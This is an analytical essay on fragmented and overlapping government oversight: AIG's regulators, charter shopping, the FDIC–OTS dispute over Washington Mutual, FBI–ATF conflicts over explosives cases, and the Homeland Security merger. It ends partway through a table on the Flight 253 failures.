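An ordinary insurer must hold capital against the claims it may have to pay. AIG Financial Products did not have to do this for its swaps, largely because of the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. The act excluded most privately negotiated derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from regulation by the CFTC and left the SEC with little power over them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found, in conclusions on AIG reprinted by Insurance Journal, that deregulation had also barred state insurance departments from supervising the swaps. The commission argued that if the states had been able to treat the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves and could not have agreed to the demands for cash or sold protection to speculators.

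Congress had deliberately created this regulatory gap, but it applied only to the contracts. AIG, which sold them, had a federal supervisor at the group level.

### How a small savings bank gave AIG its supervisor

In 1999 the OTS granted AIG a charter for a thrift, AIG Federal Savings Bank. Federal law treated a company that owned a thrift as a "savings and loan holding company", which the OTS supervised along with the company's subsidiaries. The OTS therefore became responsible for overseeing a global insurance group and its derivatives business, although the bank had about $1.1 billion in assets, roughly a thousandth of the group's total.

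Michael Finn, a regional director of the OTS, defended his agency before a congressional panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010). He argued that Congress had never asked the OTS to protect holding companies from their own mistakes. Since 1959, holding company laws had aimed to stop a parent from harming its thrift or the thrift's depositors. AIG Financial Products had no dealings with AIG's thrift, and nobody regulated credit default swaps. Other supervisors regulated or licensed the companies that held about 85 per cent of AIG's capital. The OTS had to rely on those supervisors for most of its information about the insurance companies and could demand information directly from an insurer only under certain conditions.

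Finn also said that the OTS had criticised AIG with growing severity. In March 2006 it told AIG's board of weaknesses in how AIG Financial Products tested for extreme losses and managed credit risk. In early 2007 it advised the company to reconsider the assumptions in its models because the subprime market was deteriorating. In March 2008 it lowered AIG's rating, six months before the credit rating agencies' downgrade brought on the final crisis.

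The argument about the OTS's legal purpose is serious, since an agency that exists to protect a small bank has little reason to hire experts in derivatives. The argument about the other supervisors explains little about AIG Financial Products, because no insurance department was overseeing its swaps and the OTS could not leave them to another agency. Finn acknowledged that the OTS had authority to examine a holding company together with its subsidiaries, and it did examine AIG.

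The warnings also came late. AIG Financial Products had decided in December 2005 to stop selling swaps on subprime securities, because its staff and AIG's risk managers had begun to distrust the mortgages. When the OTS recommended re-examining the models in 2007, the company had been worried about the market for more than a year. The OTS could still have pressed AIG to set cash aside or reduce the risk of the swaps it had already sold. But according to Peirce, the OTS took only a cursory look at these swaps in 2007 and put off a detailed review until 2008.

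The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission judged that the OTS lacked the capability to supervise a group as large as AIG and did not understand that it was responsible for the whole group. Peirce adds that the OTS had too few suitable examiners and kept moving responsibility for AIG between its divisions. Finn, for example, helped set up the Washington unit that supervised AIG and left it in August 2004. His regional office took over the task in July 2008, two months before the rescue.

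### The losses that state regulators oversaw

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, said AIG had "exploited a huge gap in the regulatory system". Hester Peirce, who was at the free-market Mercatus Center and later became an SEC commissioner, thinks this is only part of what happened. More than 400 regulators around the world supervised some part of AIG, and she shows that AIG's state-supervised life insurers also lost enormous sums on mortgages.

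These companies owned large portfolios of bonds, which they lent to banks and other financial firms for a fee or a small return. The borrower left cash as collateral, usually slightly more than the bonds were worth, and got it back when the loan ended. Lenders normally invest such cash in something safe that they can sell quickly. AIG, which ran the programme for its insurers, put most of it into securities backed by mortgages and other loans. At the end of 2007 such securities made up 65 per cent of AIG's pool of invested cash, compared with 26 per cent in a sample of other firms' programmes.

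Most of the loans lasted about a month, while the mortgage securities took years to pay out. AIG therefore depended on borrowers to keep renewing. From August 2007 it lent out more bonds and used the new borrowers' cash to repay those who left. The programme peaked at $94 billion that October. In September 2008 borrowers rushed to get their money back, and AIG paid out $5.2 billion on September 15 alone.

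Peirce puts the programme's losses in 2008 at about $21.5 billion. Some of the insurers lost more than the capital they held at the start of the year. AIG Annuity, which Texas supervised, began 2008 with $4.9 billion in capital and lost $7.1 billion. After the rescue, AIG put about $20 billion into its insurers, most of it government money. Between the rescue and the end of 2008, the borrowers of AIG's securities received $43.8 billion with the government's help, not far short of the $49.6 billion paid to the buyers of its swaps.

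State insurance departments had the power to examine the programme, and New York had approved one company's participation in it. But AIG pooled the securities of insurers from many states. Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent during the crisis, later said that because of the pooling "several states were all somewhat responsible for it". This shared responsibility resembles Buzbee's regulatory commons.

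The regulators say they began asking questions in 2006 and told AIG to wind the programme down in 2007. Peirce found no written record of such an order, and AIG's chief risk officer did not remember their concern. The GAO found that the lead state regulator for life insurance had reviewed the programme before mid-2007 without major concerns. Texas examiners identified the problem later that year. In November 2007 they raised it with other agencies at a meeting of AIG's supervisors that the OTS had organised, but by then AIG could not sell the securities without taking large losses.

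Dinallo disputes the importance of the securities lending. He argued that the government would not have needed to rescue AIG if AIG Financial Products had not existed, because only the swaps threatened the wider financial system. David Merkel, an actuary who had worked for AIG, examined the insurers' accounts and concluded that with no swaps and no rescue, some of the life and mortgage insurers would have become insolvent, but AIG as a whole would probably have survived. The securities lending may therefore not have been enough to bring AIG down, but it still shows that a risk can grow very large in companies whose regulators have full power over them.

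AIG's own managers had made a similar mistake. In late 2005, AIG Financial Products was withdrawing from subprime mortgages while the investment department was buying more of them for the insurers, even though both were under the same chief executive and board. The company's auditor pointed out the contradiction in November 2007 and suggested that nobody was comparing risks across the group. Yet the chief credit officer later said that he had regularly told every unit of his concerns about housing, and that some had chosen not to listen.

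### Countrywide and charter shopping

In 2007 Countrywide Financial, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, exchanged its national bank charter for a thrift charter, which moved its supervision from the OCC and the Fed to the OTS. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's explanation that Countrywide switched because the OCC had begun to look harder at how it valued houses and the Fed disapproved of "option" mortgages. These mortgages let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

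The OTS had a financial reason to welcome the company, because both it and the OCC depended on fees from the firms they chartered. *Neglect and Inaction*, a criticism of the bank regulators by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argues that both agencies came to treat banks as customers and hesitated to do anything that might make one leave. The commission accused AIG, too, of selecting a weak regulator when it chose the OTS.

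Countrywide's move is good evidence that a firm may try to escape a strict supervisor, but it does not show that the new supervisor was more lenient or that leniency caused losses. Comparing the firms under two agencies would not show this either, because riskier firms may choose the agency they expect to be more lenient. More of that agency's firms would then fail even if its examiners were just as strict.

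Agarwal and colleagues got around this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal officials examine in turn, every twelve or eighteen months, on a schedule the banks do not control. This let them compare how two agencies judged the same bank under the same rules. They used examinations from 1996 to 2010, each of which ended in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). The rating covers capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes.

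Federal examiners were consistently stricter than state examiners and made 62 per cent of the downgrades. Among banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System, where the Fed alternated examinations with the states, the federal share was 73 per cent. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, which leaves most to the examiner's discretion. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending growth did not slow.

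Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the federal examiners were simply too strict by looking at what happened to the banks later. Banks were more likely to end up in serious difficulty if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. The economists traced the leniency to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and trained staff. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

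Agarwal and colleagues admit that they cannot prove that leniency caused the failures, since nobody assigned lenient regulators to states at random. In their 2013 draft they wrote that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the version published in 2014 they wrote that it "may" do so. The alternating schedule also applied only to banks whose last rating was 1 or 2, and it left out the largest banks. The comparison does not cover the OTS either. It shows that the examiner's identity matters, which gives a bank a reason to shop for an examiner, but it does not measure the effects of shopping.

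David Zaring and Dain Donelson tested the complaint about the OTS more directly by comparing shareholder returns on publicly traded thrifts and banks during 2008. Zaring reports in The Regulatory Review's *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* that thrifts did only marginally worse, if at all, and that the gap that opened late in the year was not statistically significant. Firms that had switched to or from a thrift charter shortly before or during the crisis did not differ significantly from the rest.

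Thrifts specialise in home loans, so one might have expected a housing crash to hurt them far more than other banks even under a strict supervisor. The small difference therefore counts in the OTS's favour. But the samples of firms that switched were small, and Zaring does not regard the results as definitive. Share prices also measure investors' losses, and are a poor measure of losses to borrowers or to the deposit insurance fund. An average over many thrifts may not reflect the importance of a few giants such as Washington Mutual, an OTS-supervised thrift whose failure in September 2008 was the largest of any American bank.

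The two studies are compatible, because regulators can differ in strictness even if the most criticised one did not supervise an unusually bad group of firms. There is strong evidence that examiners apply the same rules differently, but only weak evidence, mainly from a few prominent cases, that charter shopping made the crisis much worse.

### Three causes and what a merger would have done about them

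People who blamed "fragmented" regulation for the crisis often treated three different failures as one. In some cases no agency had the power to act, in others an agency had the power but did not use it, and no agency was responsible for monitoring the financial system as a whole.

The lack of power is clearest for privately negotiated swaps. The GAO also pointed to nonbank mortgage lenders, hedge funds and credit rating agencies, all of which had grown important under lighter regulation. Merging the agencies would not have fixed this by itself. If Congress had combined the CFTC, the SEC and the banking agencies in 2001 but changed nothing else in the law, the new agency would have had no more power to set reserves for AIG's swaps than the old ones did. Closing the gap required a new law, which Congress could pass with or without a merger.

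The OTS had authority over AIG Financial Products, and the state insurance departments over the securities lending. A single regulator would have had real advantages, because it would have had no other agency to rely on and firms could not have escaped it by changing charter, unless they moved the business abroad. But a merger might not have supplied examiners who understood the swaps or were willing to confront a profitable company. Peirce suggests that the top credit ratings on the mortgage securities may have reassured the state regulators just as they had reassured AIG. Officials in a merged agency would have read the same ratings and might well have made the same mistake.

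A single regulator might also turn out to be the lenient one. Before the alternating schedule began, many state-chartered banks faced state and federal oversight at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and thrifts before and after the change. Once the examiners took turns, the state-chartered banks received more favourable ratings and held slightly less capital. The economists assume that the stricter examiner had prevailed earlier. If so, having two examiners at once checked the more lenient of them, though it also meant more paperwork for the banks. Researchers could measure the state examiners' leniency only because a second agency rated the same banks.

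The case for unifying the agencies is strongest where nobody was watching the whole system. AIG's swaps, its securities lending and the portfolios of many banks all depended on the same American mortgages, and an agency that saw only one of these could easily underestimate the danger. The GAO found that no regulator was responsible for assessing risks across the financial system. A merged agency could have done this, and so could a new body alongside the existing ones.

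Giving someone the task of watching the whole financial system does not ensure that they will do it well. According to Peirce, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysed before Lehman failed whether AIG's collapse would endanger the system, and concluded that it would not. Days later the Fed rescued the company. The judgement may have been reasonable while Lehman was still in business, but it shows how hard such assessments are even for officials with a system-wide view. Britain had placed most financial supervision under a single regulator before the crisis, and its government also had to rescue large banks.

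### The 2010 remedy and what remains of it

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which dealt with each failure separately and merged few agencies. It abolished the OTS and divided its work among the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC. Firms could no longer avoid other regulators by choosing a thrift charter, though banks could still choose between state and national charters.

The act also brought privately negotiated swaps under regulation but divided them between the CFTC and the SEC, depending on what each contract refers to. Many standard swaps now have to go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects cash from both. Peirce objects that AIG's swaps were too unusual for a clearing house to handle. That is a fair criticism of clearing as a remedy for AIG, but the act also required regulators to set capital and cash requirements for dealers in uncleared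 swaps.

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch the whole system. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other voting members are the heads of the main federal financial agencies and an independent insurance expert. The council can place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the country's financial stability. Finn, speaking for an agency that was about to disappear, had asked for a single systemic regulator with broad authority. Congress instead chose a committee of regulators, which is close to the coordination that Freeman and Rossi prefer to merging agencies.

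The council placed AIG under the Fed in 2013, together with the insurer Prudential and the finance company GE Capital, and added the insurer MetLife in 2014. A federal judge overturned the decision on MetLife in 2016, and the council released GE Capital that year, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. It has not placed another such company under the Fed since.

The council still exists in 2026, but in December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would pay more attention to economic growth and to rules that place an undue burden on financial firms. The SEC, the CFTC and the federal banking agencies remain separate. New York's state financial regulator now supervises AIG as a group.

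## Turf wars: Washington Mutual and the dispute over explosives

Agencies with overlapping authority sometimes fail because each wants a job to itself. Two American disputes of the 2000s are unusually well documented because inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, later examined them. In one, the OTS restricted the FDIC's access to Washington Mutual, a savings bank whose deposits the FDIC insured. In the other, the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) fought over who should investigate bombs, although both were part of the Justice Department.

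### Why agencies defend territory

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that officials who fight over territory often care more about autonomy than about bigger budgets. Autonomy depends largely on having an undisputed claim to a task. An agency with no rivals can keep a clear sense of its mission, and its head spends less time bargaining with outsiders. Wilson's theory explains why agencies are wary of joint ventures and why they sometimes turn down work that would make them larger. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. In 1970 he also resisted a White House surveillance plan, partly to protect the bureau's territory.

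In The Regulatory Review's *We Live in an Interagency World*, the legal scholar Jason Marisam disputes the stereotype of constant turf battles, arguing that agencies gain power from one another by cooperating. An agency that lacks some expertise borrows it, and the agency that lends it gains influence over decisions outside its own field. Marisam also disputes the common view that shared authority only weakens a President. When a problem touches two fields, he argues, shared authority lets the President steer each field through the agency that normally runs it, which would not be possible if one agency had sole control of the problem.

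Marisam's short essay does not measure how often agencies cooperate, but his argument suggests they might do so when they have different skills to trade. Agencies that can do the same work have more reason to see each other as a threat.

### The insurer and the loan files

Washington Mutual (WaMu) had $188 billion in insured deposits and made many risky home loans. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified serious problems in WaMu's lending and risk management from 2004 to 2008. The bank promised to correct them but did not, and the OTS took no enforcement action until WaMu was losing billions of dollars.

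The FDIC would have to protect depositors if WaMu failed, so it monitored the bank independently. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, gives the bank's ratings from both the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision.

| Period | FDIC's view of the risk to its fund (A is lowest, E highest) | OTS's rating of the bank (1 is best, 5 worst) |
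|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to early 2004 | B | 2 |
| Mid-2004 to March 2007 | B/C | 2 |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

The FDIC's letter ratings reflected its concern about possible future losses, while the OTS's numerical ratings were based mostly on the bank's current condition. Regulations tied WaMu's insurance premium to the OTS's rating and the bank's capital, so the FDIC's growing concern did not by itself raise the premium. WaMu paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006.

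Until 2005 the FDIC and the OTS worked well together. The FDIC was the main federal supervisor of a smaller bank that WaMu's parent company owned, and the OTS routinely used FDIC examiners to help its own. When the smaller bank merged into WaMu in 2005, the FDIC lost its supervisory role. It still had one examiner dedicated to WaMu, but under a 2002 agreement it needed the OTS's permission to bring in others. To get permission, the FDIC had to show that WaMu was already in trouble or that its condition was deteriorating. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

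The FDIC asked for access to WaMu every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 the OTS agreed, but it kept FDIC examiners away from a subprime lender that belonged to WaMu's parent. On September 1, 2006, it refused the request, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with any of its findings. The FDIC replied that the agencies' agreement on access did not require a disagreement. On November 10 the OTS partly relented and let the FDIC's dedicated examiner work at the bank while the OTS team was there. In 2007 it admitted more FDIC examiners but would not let them read the files on individual home loans. The FDIC wanted those files because it doubted that the OTS had reviewed them properly. In 2008 the OTS again granted access, but complained that nine examiners were a lot.

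The OTS had some justification. The agreement required the FDIC to rely on the main supervisor's work as far as possible, to spare banks duplicate examinations. The OTS had also planned its own review of high-risk lending and offered to share the results.

The OTS also had a financial interest in WaMu. According to Financial Planning's *WaMu policing slammed Levin blames OTS execs*, the bank's fees provided a significant part of the OTS's budget, and in May 2007 the OTS's director, John Reich, described WaMu's chief executive as his "largest constituent". But letting the FDIC in would have cost the OTS fees only if the extra scrutiny had driven WaMu to change its charter. The inspectors general observed that the OTS took the FDIC's requests as an insult to its examiners' abilities, which fits Wilson's emphasis on autonomy.

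### The rating dispute of 2008

In 2007, after the near-collapse of Countrywide, the FDIC's chairman asked staff for a new model of how much capital a bank would need to survive future losses. The model indicated that WaMu needed another $5 billion. By May 8, 2008, FDIC officials were objecting to the OTS's plan to keep the bank's rating at 3. On August 11 they explained in writing why it should be 4, a rating that would normally lead the OTS to take formal enforcement action.

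After regional officials failed to agree, a senior FDIC official told the OTS's chief operating officer on September 8 that the FDIC intended to rate WaMu a 4, and asked for a meeting that week. The OTS official insisted that regional staff first finish the procedure for settling differences. Two days later the FDIC went directly to WaMu's new chief executive. The OTS accepted the lower rating on September 18 and closed the bank on September 25.

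The FDIC could take enforcement action itself, but the procedure was slow. It had to recommend action to the OTS, allow 60 days for a response and then ask its own board, whose members included the OTS's director. A faster procedure for emergencies also required the board's agreement. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS.

These events are partly the story of an agency that saw the danger but was shut out by a rival. The FDIC asked for the loan files in 2007, and lax lending turned out to be one of the main causes of WaMu's failure. The FDIC also recognised before the OTS did that the bank deserved a rating of 4.

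But the FDIC had accepted the OTS's rating of 2 in every earlier year, because borrowers were still repaying their loans and WaMu was profitable. Despite what its examiners learned on their visits, it did not challenge the OTS until mid-2008. The OTS's examiners had also found many of the weaknesses. For years the FDIC's second opinion on the rating added little, because both agencies judged the bank mainly by its current results and so their errors were correlated. They disagreed openly only after the FDIC adopted a forward-looking model. A single regulator could have built the same model, but the FDIC had a particular reason to, since its fund would bear the losses.

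### What the delay may have cost

JPMorgan Chase bought WaMu for $1.9 billion, and the insurance fund lost nothing. WaMu's shareholders lost money, but it is uncertain how much of this an earlier downgrade would have prevented. By 2008 WaMu already held many poorly underwritten mortgages. Raising $5 billion might have been easier in May than in September, when other large financial firms were collapsing, but it might not have been enough.

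The delay affected what WaMu paid for insurance. The standard rate for a well-capitalised bank rated 4 was 28 cents a year for every $100 of deposits, compared with 10 cents for one rated 3. It was also lucky for the insurance fund that WaMu had a buyer. The failure of IndyMac, a thrift about a tenth of WaMu's size, had used up 24 per cent of the fund's balance. The OTS had also rated IndyMac 2 until it was close to failing.

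Earlier access might have mattered more than an earlier downgrade. If the FDIC had read the loan files in 2006, it could have pressed for stricter lending while WaMu was still making the loans. But the FDIC might have seen the weak files and concluded, as it did about WaMu's other known risks, that it could not justify a lower rating while the loans were in good standing.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that after the failure, the agencies revised their agreement to make it easier for the FDIC to examine banks it insured but did not supervise.

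### Two bureaus at the scene of a bomb

The FDIC was an independent agency and the OTS was part of the Treasury, so no official directly above both could easily settle their quarrel. The FBI and the ATF, by contrast, have both answered to the Attorney General since 2003, when Congress moved the ATF's law enforcement work from the Treasury to the Justice Department.

The FBI and the ATF both have authority to investigate most federal crimes involving explosives. The FBI claims any bombing that may be terrorism, and the ATF claims any criminal use of explosives, whatever the motive. At the start of an investigation, when nobody knows the motive, both agencies can plausibly claim the case.

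The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Explosives Investigation Coordination* (2009) describes disputes between ATF and the FBI in six of the eight places its auditors visited. In some areas agents raced each other to the scene, and some managers admitted they assumed that whoever arrived first would lead. In April 2005 ATF agents were first to reach a fire at houses under construction in Lake Sammamish, Washington. They found a banner in the name of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, and sent it to an ATF laboratory in California. The FBI argued that the banner made the fire domestic terrorism, took over the investigation, and retrieved the banner for its own laboratory. Years later, agents from both bureaus still called this the low point of their relationship.

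In December 2008 a bomb outside a bank in Woodburn, Oregon, killed a local bomb technician. Local prosecutors asked the ATF to investigate, but the FBI objected, partly because the technician had trained at its school.

Of the explosives specialists who answered the auditors' survey, 33 per cent at the ATF and 40 per cent at the FBI had been personally involved in a dispute between the bureaus in the previous two fiscal years. Most specialists agreed that disputes delayed investigations and confused local police. Of the 61 managers who responded, 50 said that the bureaus worked well together, although most of these 50 mentioned isolated problems. Only 34 of 239 state and local bomb squad commanders reported a dispute. The specialists were more likely to meet their counterparts from the other bureau at work, but they were also parties to the disputes, so the commanders' answers may give a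 better idea of how often the disputes affected others.

The rivalry also led to duplication. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft ordered the bureaus to use one database of explosives incidents, run by the ATF. The FBI handed over its existing records but reported nothing afterwards, and recorded 4,454 incidents from 2004 to 2008 in a separate internal database. Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the ATF also entered only 248 of the 819 explosives cases it opened between March and June 2008 in the shared database.

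The FBI opened a $23 million school for bomb technicians at Redstone Arsenal, an army base in Alabama, in 2004. The ATF later spent $28.5 million building its own training centre there. Their courses on investigating explosion scenes were essentially the same. Ashcroft had ordered a board to consider combining the training, but it never met. Another board, on the bureaus' laboratories, formed in September 2004 but had made no recommendations five years later.

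Marisam's argument helps to explain why the bureaus cooperated so little. The OTS had welcomed FDIC examiners when they provided extra help. But at least 80 per cent of the specialists in each bureau said the other bureau duplicated abilities already at the scene, so neither had much to offer the other.

The ATF and the FBI handled live bombs differently, and the difference had some value. ATF technicians sometimes took a device apart when the FBI's training called for destroying it. The ATF said that its technician in Seattle moved a jar of suspected explosive by remote control and so saved a paper with the formula on it. Of the local commanders who had seen the ATF propose non-standard methods, 54 per cent said that the intact evidence benefited cases, and the same share had worried about the safety of people at the scene.

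### What their common superior did

Ashcroft's 2004 memorandum gave the ATF control of all explosives investigations, with two exceptions. The FBI would keep cases in its traditional areas, such as bank robbery and organised crime, and a joint terrorism task force would lead if it determined that an incident was terrorism. The memorandum did not make clear who should lead before the task force made that determination. But under the text published by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, had to resolve all disputes over jurisdiction.

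A case in Dodge City, Kansas, soon showed that this could work. After a bombing that arose from a domestic dispute, FBI agents investigated for several hours without telling the ATF. The local US Attorney asked Washington for guidance, and the Deputy Attorney General's office answered that the ATF should lead unless someone determined that the incident was terrorism. This answered the main question, but the office never made it formal national policy.

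The auditors found that for more than four years the Deputy Attorney General's office did not use its authority to resolve the conflict between the bureaus. Four people held the post in that time, and several officials said the office's leadership on the issue weakened after James Comey left in 2005. A new agreement between the bureaus in 2008 did not mention the Deputy Attorney General's role and left disputes to the bureaus' managers. It was no clearer than the old one. Of the FBI's specialists, 46 per cent thought it meant the FBI led until terrorism could be ruled out, while 40 per cent of the ATF's specialists thought the ATF led until someone established a link to terrorism or another FBI matter.

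A common superior therefore did not end the turf war, which is consistent with Freeman and Rossi's doubts about mergers. But a superior could help. In the Kansas case, one letter from Washington settled a question that neither bureau could have settled for the other. The bureaus did not need a superior to intervene where responsibility was already clear. When a bomb exploded at the federal courthouse in San Diego in May 2008, both accepted that an attack on a federal building was the FBI's case, and the ATF supported the FBI.

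In 2010 the acting Deputy Attorney General, Gary Grindler, finally issued a national rule. Talking Points Memo's *Top DOJ Official Tells ATF, FBI to End Turf Wars* reports that the FBI would lead cases linked to domestic or international terrorism, and the ATF would lead when there was "no credible nexus". Grindler also ordered the bureaus to prepare a joint training plan. The rule ended the ATF's claim to domestic terrorism cases, but leadership still depended on motive, which investigators may not know at first.

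GAO's *Law Enforcement Coordination* (2011) examined four Justice Department agencies, including the FBI and the ATF. According to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Agents Say Turf Wars Have Negatively Affected Investigations*, a third of the 315 agents surveyed had experienced disagreements with another agency in the past five years, and 78 per cent of those said an investigation had suffered to some degree. Most of that period came before Grindler's rule, so the results do not show whether the rule worked.

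The ATF is still a separate bureau in 2026. In 2025 the Justice Department proposed merging it into the Drug Enforcement Administration, but by January 2026 the Trump administration had quietly dropped the plan, as Perez, Rabinowitz and Lybrand (2026) reported in *The DOJ tried to merge DEA and ATF*, citing people briefed on the matter. Gun control groups feared that the merger would sideline the ATF's work. Gun rights groups had long wanted to abolish the ATF, but they preferred a separate ATF because they thought it would be weaker than a merged agency, which they feared would enforce the gun laws more aggressively. One warned of an "authoritarian 'super-agency'". The bureau still investigates about 3,500 arson and explosives cases a year, according to Federal News Network's *ATF’s new director seeks a new paradigm in regulation, enforcement* (2026).

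### The cost of overlap and the cost of unsettled disputes

Overlap creates expense and extra work even when agencies don't quarrel. Two bureaus that both train bomb investigators will spend more than one would, and a bank with two sets of examiners has to answer more questions. A government can avoid this only by giving up some of the duplication, which might mean losing a useful second method, such as the FDIC's capital model or the ATF's way of preserving evidence.

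The department could have prevented most of the races to bomb scenes and the arguments in front of local police without merging the bureaus. It could have told one bureau to lead until the motive became clear and then hand over the case if necessary. Someone above the bureaus would have had to enforce that rule, because they rarely gave up cases. By the ATF's count, the FBI transferred about 26 explosives cases a year to it between 2003 and 2008, and the ATF transferred about seven to the FBI.

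At WaMu the agencies did have a rule, but it let the OTS decide whether the FDIC had good enough reason to check the OTS's work. The inspectors general recommended giving the FDIC access to large banks without first having to prove that they were risky. This would have kept the second opinion and removed the OTS's power to obstruct it, though it would also have made some extra work for the banks.

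Merging the two agencies would also have ended the dispute over access, but it would not have reconciled their aims. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, explained in August 2008 that the OTS wanted to keep WaMu in business, while the FDIC wanted to resolve its problems quickly, before the bank lost more value. The head of a merged agency would have had to choose between these aims. If he had favoured keeping the bank open, there would have been no separate insurer to warn WaMu's chief executive.

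## Two mergers tested: American security agencies after 2001 and Britain's single financial regulator

After September 11, Congress merged most of the agencies that guard American borders, ports and airports into a Department of Homeland Security. It then gave the intelligence agencies, which stayed separate, a common head and a joint centre on terrorism. Britain already had a single financial regulator, which by the end of 2001 supervised banks, insurers and markets. Supporters of these changes expected information to be shared more widely and responsibility to become clearer. A bank run tested the British arrangement in September 2007, and a bomber tested the American one in December 2009.

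### Twenty-two agencies in one department

President George W. Bush opposed a new department for months after the attacks. In June 2002 he proposed one much larger than Congress had been considering. Congress approved it that November, and in 2003 the department absorbed 22 agencies with some 170,000 employees. (Freeman and Rossi's figure of more than forty counts parts of agencies.) The department took in the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and divided the work of the INS among three bureaus.

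The merger left out the CIA and the FBI, so it could not fix the failures between those two agencies before September 11. It did make someone responsible for protecting targets inside the country against a foreign threat, which had been nobody's job in the summer of 2001. It also simplified work at the border, because customs, immigration and agricultural inspectors at the same airport now worked for one bureau instead of three different departments.

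Congress did not merge the committees that oversaw these agencies. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) argues that dividing oversight this way makes the country less secure, takes up time that the department's leaders need for their jobs, and shifts power from Congress to the executive. If this is right, dispersion can weaken a check as well as provide one, because a committee that sees only a small part of a department is poorly placed to challenge its head.

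### The duties the merger crowded out

Many of the merged agencies also did work unrelated to terrorism. The Coast Guard, for example, inspects ships and responds to oil spills. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that the merger drew agencies away from such duties by giving them new security tasks without enough new money, so they had to take staff and funds from their older work. In their view, the President supported such a large department partly because this served his domestic goals, letting him weaken a regulatory programme without asking Congress to repeal it. They also think that security suffered.

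Cohen and colleagues also see the creation of Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department as attempts to increase presidential control, including over functions unrelated to the reorganisations' stated purposes.

In *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, Cuéllar, one of the three, describes how the merger affected the Coast Guard, the largest bureau in the new department. Legislators from both parties had foreseen the pressure on its environmental and safety work and tried to keep it out of the merger. They failed, although the act instructed the department to preserve the bureau's older missions. Cuéllar found that new missions, budget changes and the reorganisation itself still constrained the Coast Guard's regulatory work.

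The claim about the President's motives is inferred from what he chose to include, and it is hard to prove. Part of the shift would have happened without a merger, because any government would have told the Coast Guard to spend more time guarding ports after September 11. The argument about money is stronger. An agency with its own head and budget can defend an unfashionable duty before Congress, but the head of a bureau within a larger department has to persuade a secretary who may care more about something else.

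FEMA faced this problem when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Its director had once dealt directly with the President, but FEMA was now part of a department preoccupied with terrorism. The federal response was slow, and many critics blamed the merger. State and local officials also made serious mistakes, and FEMA's own leaders had little experience of disasters. In 2006 Congress strengthened FEMA but left it in the department. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, pointed out that the last major merger of this kind had been Carter's creation of FEMA, which was small by comparison.

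### One director and one centre for terrorism

The intelligence reorganisation was more limited. Until 2004 the director of the CIA was also the nominal head of all the intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act gave that second job to a new Director of National Intelligence, who advises the President and prepares the agencies' joint budget. But the CIA kept its own director, the FBI stayed in the Justice Department, and the NSA in the Defense Department. The Director could set their priorities but could not command them as a minister commands a ministry.

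The same act created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) within the Director's office, though the CIA kept its own counterterrorism centre. Congress made the NCTC the government's main body for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism, and its central store of information on known and suspected terrorists. Its staff could search the databases of every intelligence agency and law enforcement records.

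### The bomb on Flight 253

On December 25, 2009, a 23-year-old Nigerian, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off an explosive hidden in his clothing as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam approached Detroit. The explosive burned but did not explode properly. Dianne Feinstein and Kit Bond, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, said this was the only reason the attack failed.

The government already knew a good deal about Abdulmutallab. His father had gone to the American embassy in Abuja that November to warn that his son was involved with extremists in Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. Intelligence agencies also had reports that partly identified him, and they knew that al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the group's Yemeni branch, was planning attacks.

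Officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided that the evidence justified only an entry in the NCTC's general database. That database feeds the watchlists that airlines and border officers use, but an entry alone does not stop anyone from flying. Abdulmutallab also held a valid American visa. The consular officer in Abuja could have found it with the passport number or a search that allowed for different spellings.

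The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. The table groups them by agency.

| Agency | Points of failure |
|---|---|
| State Department | It did not revoke the visa |
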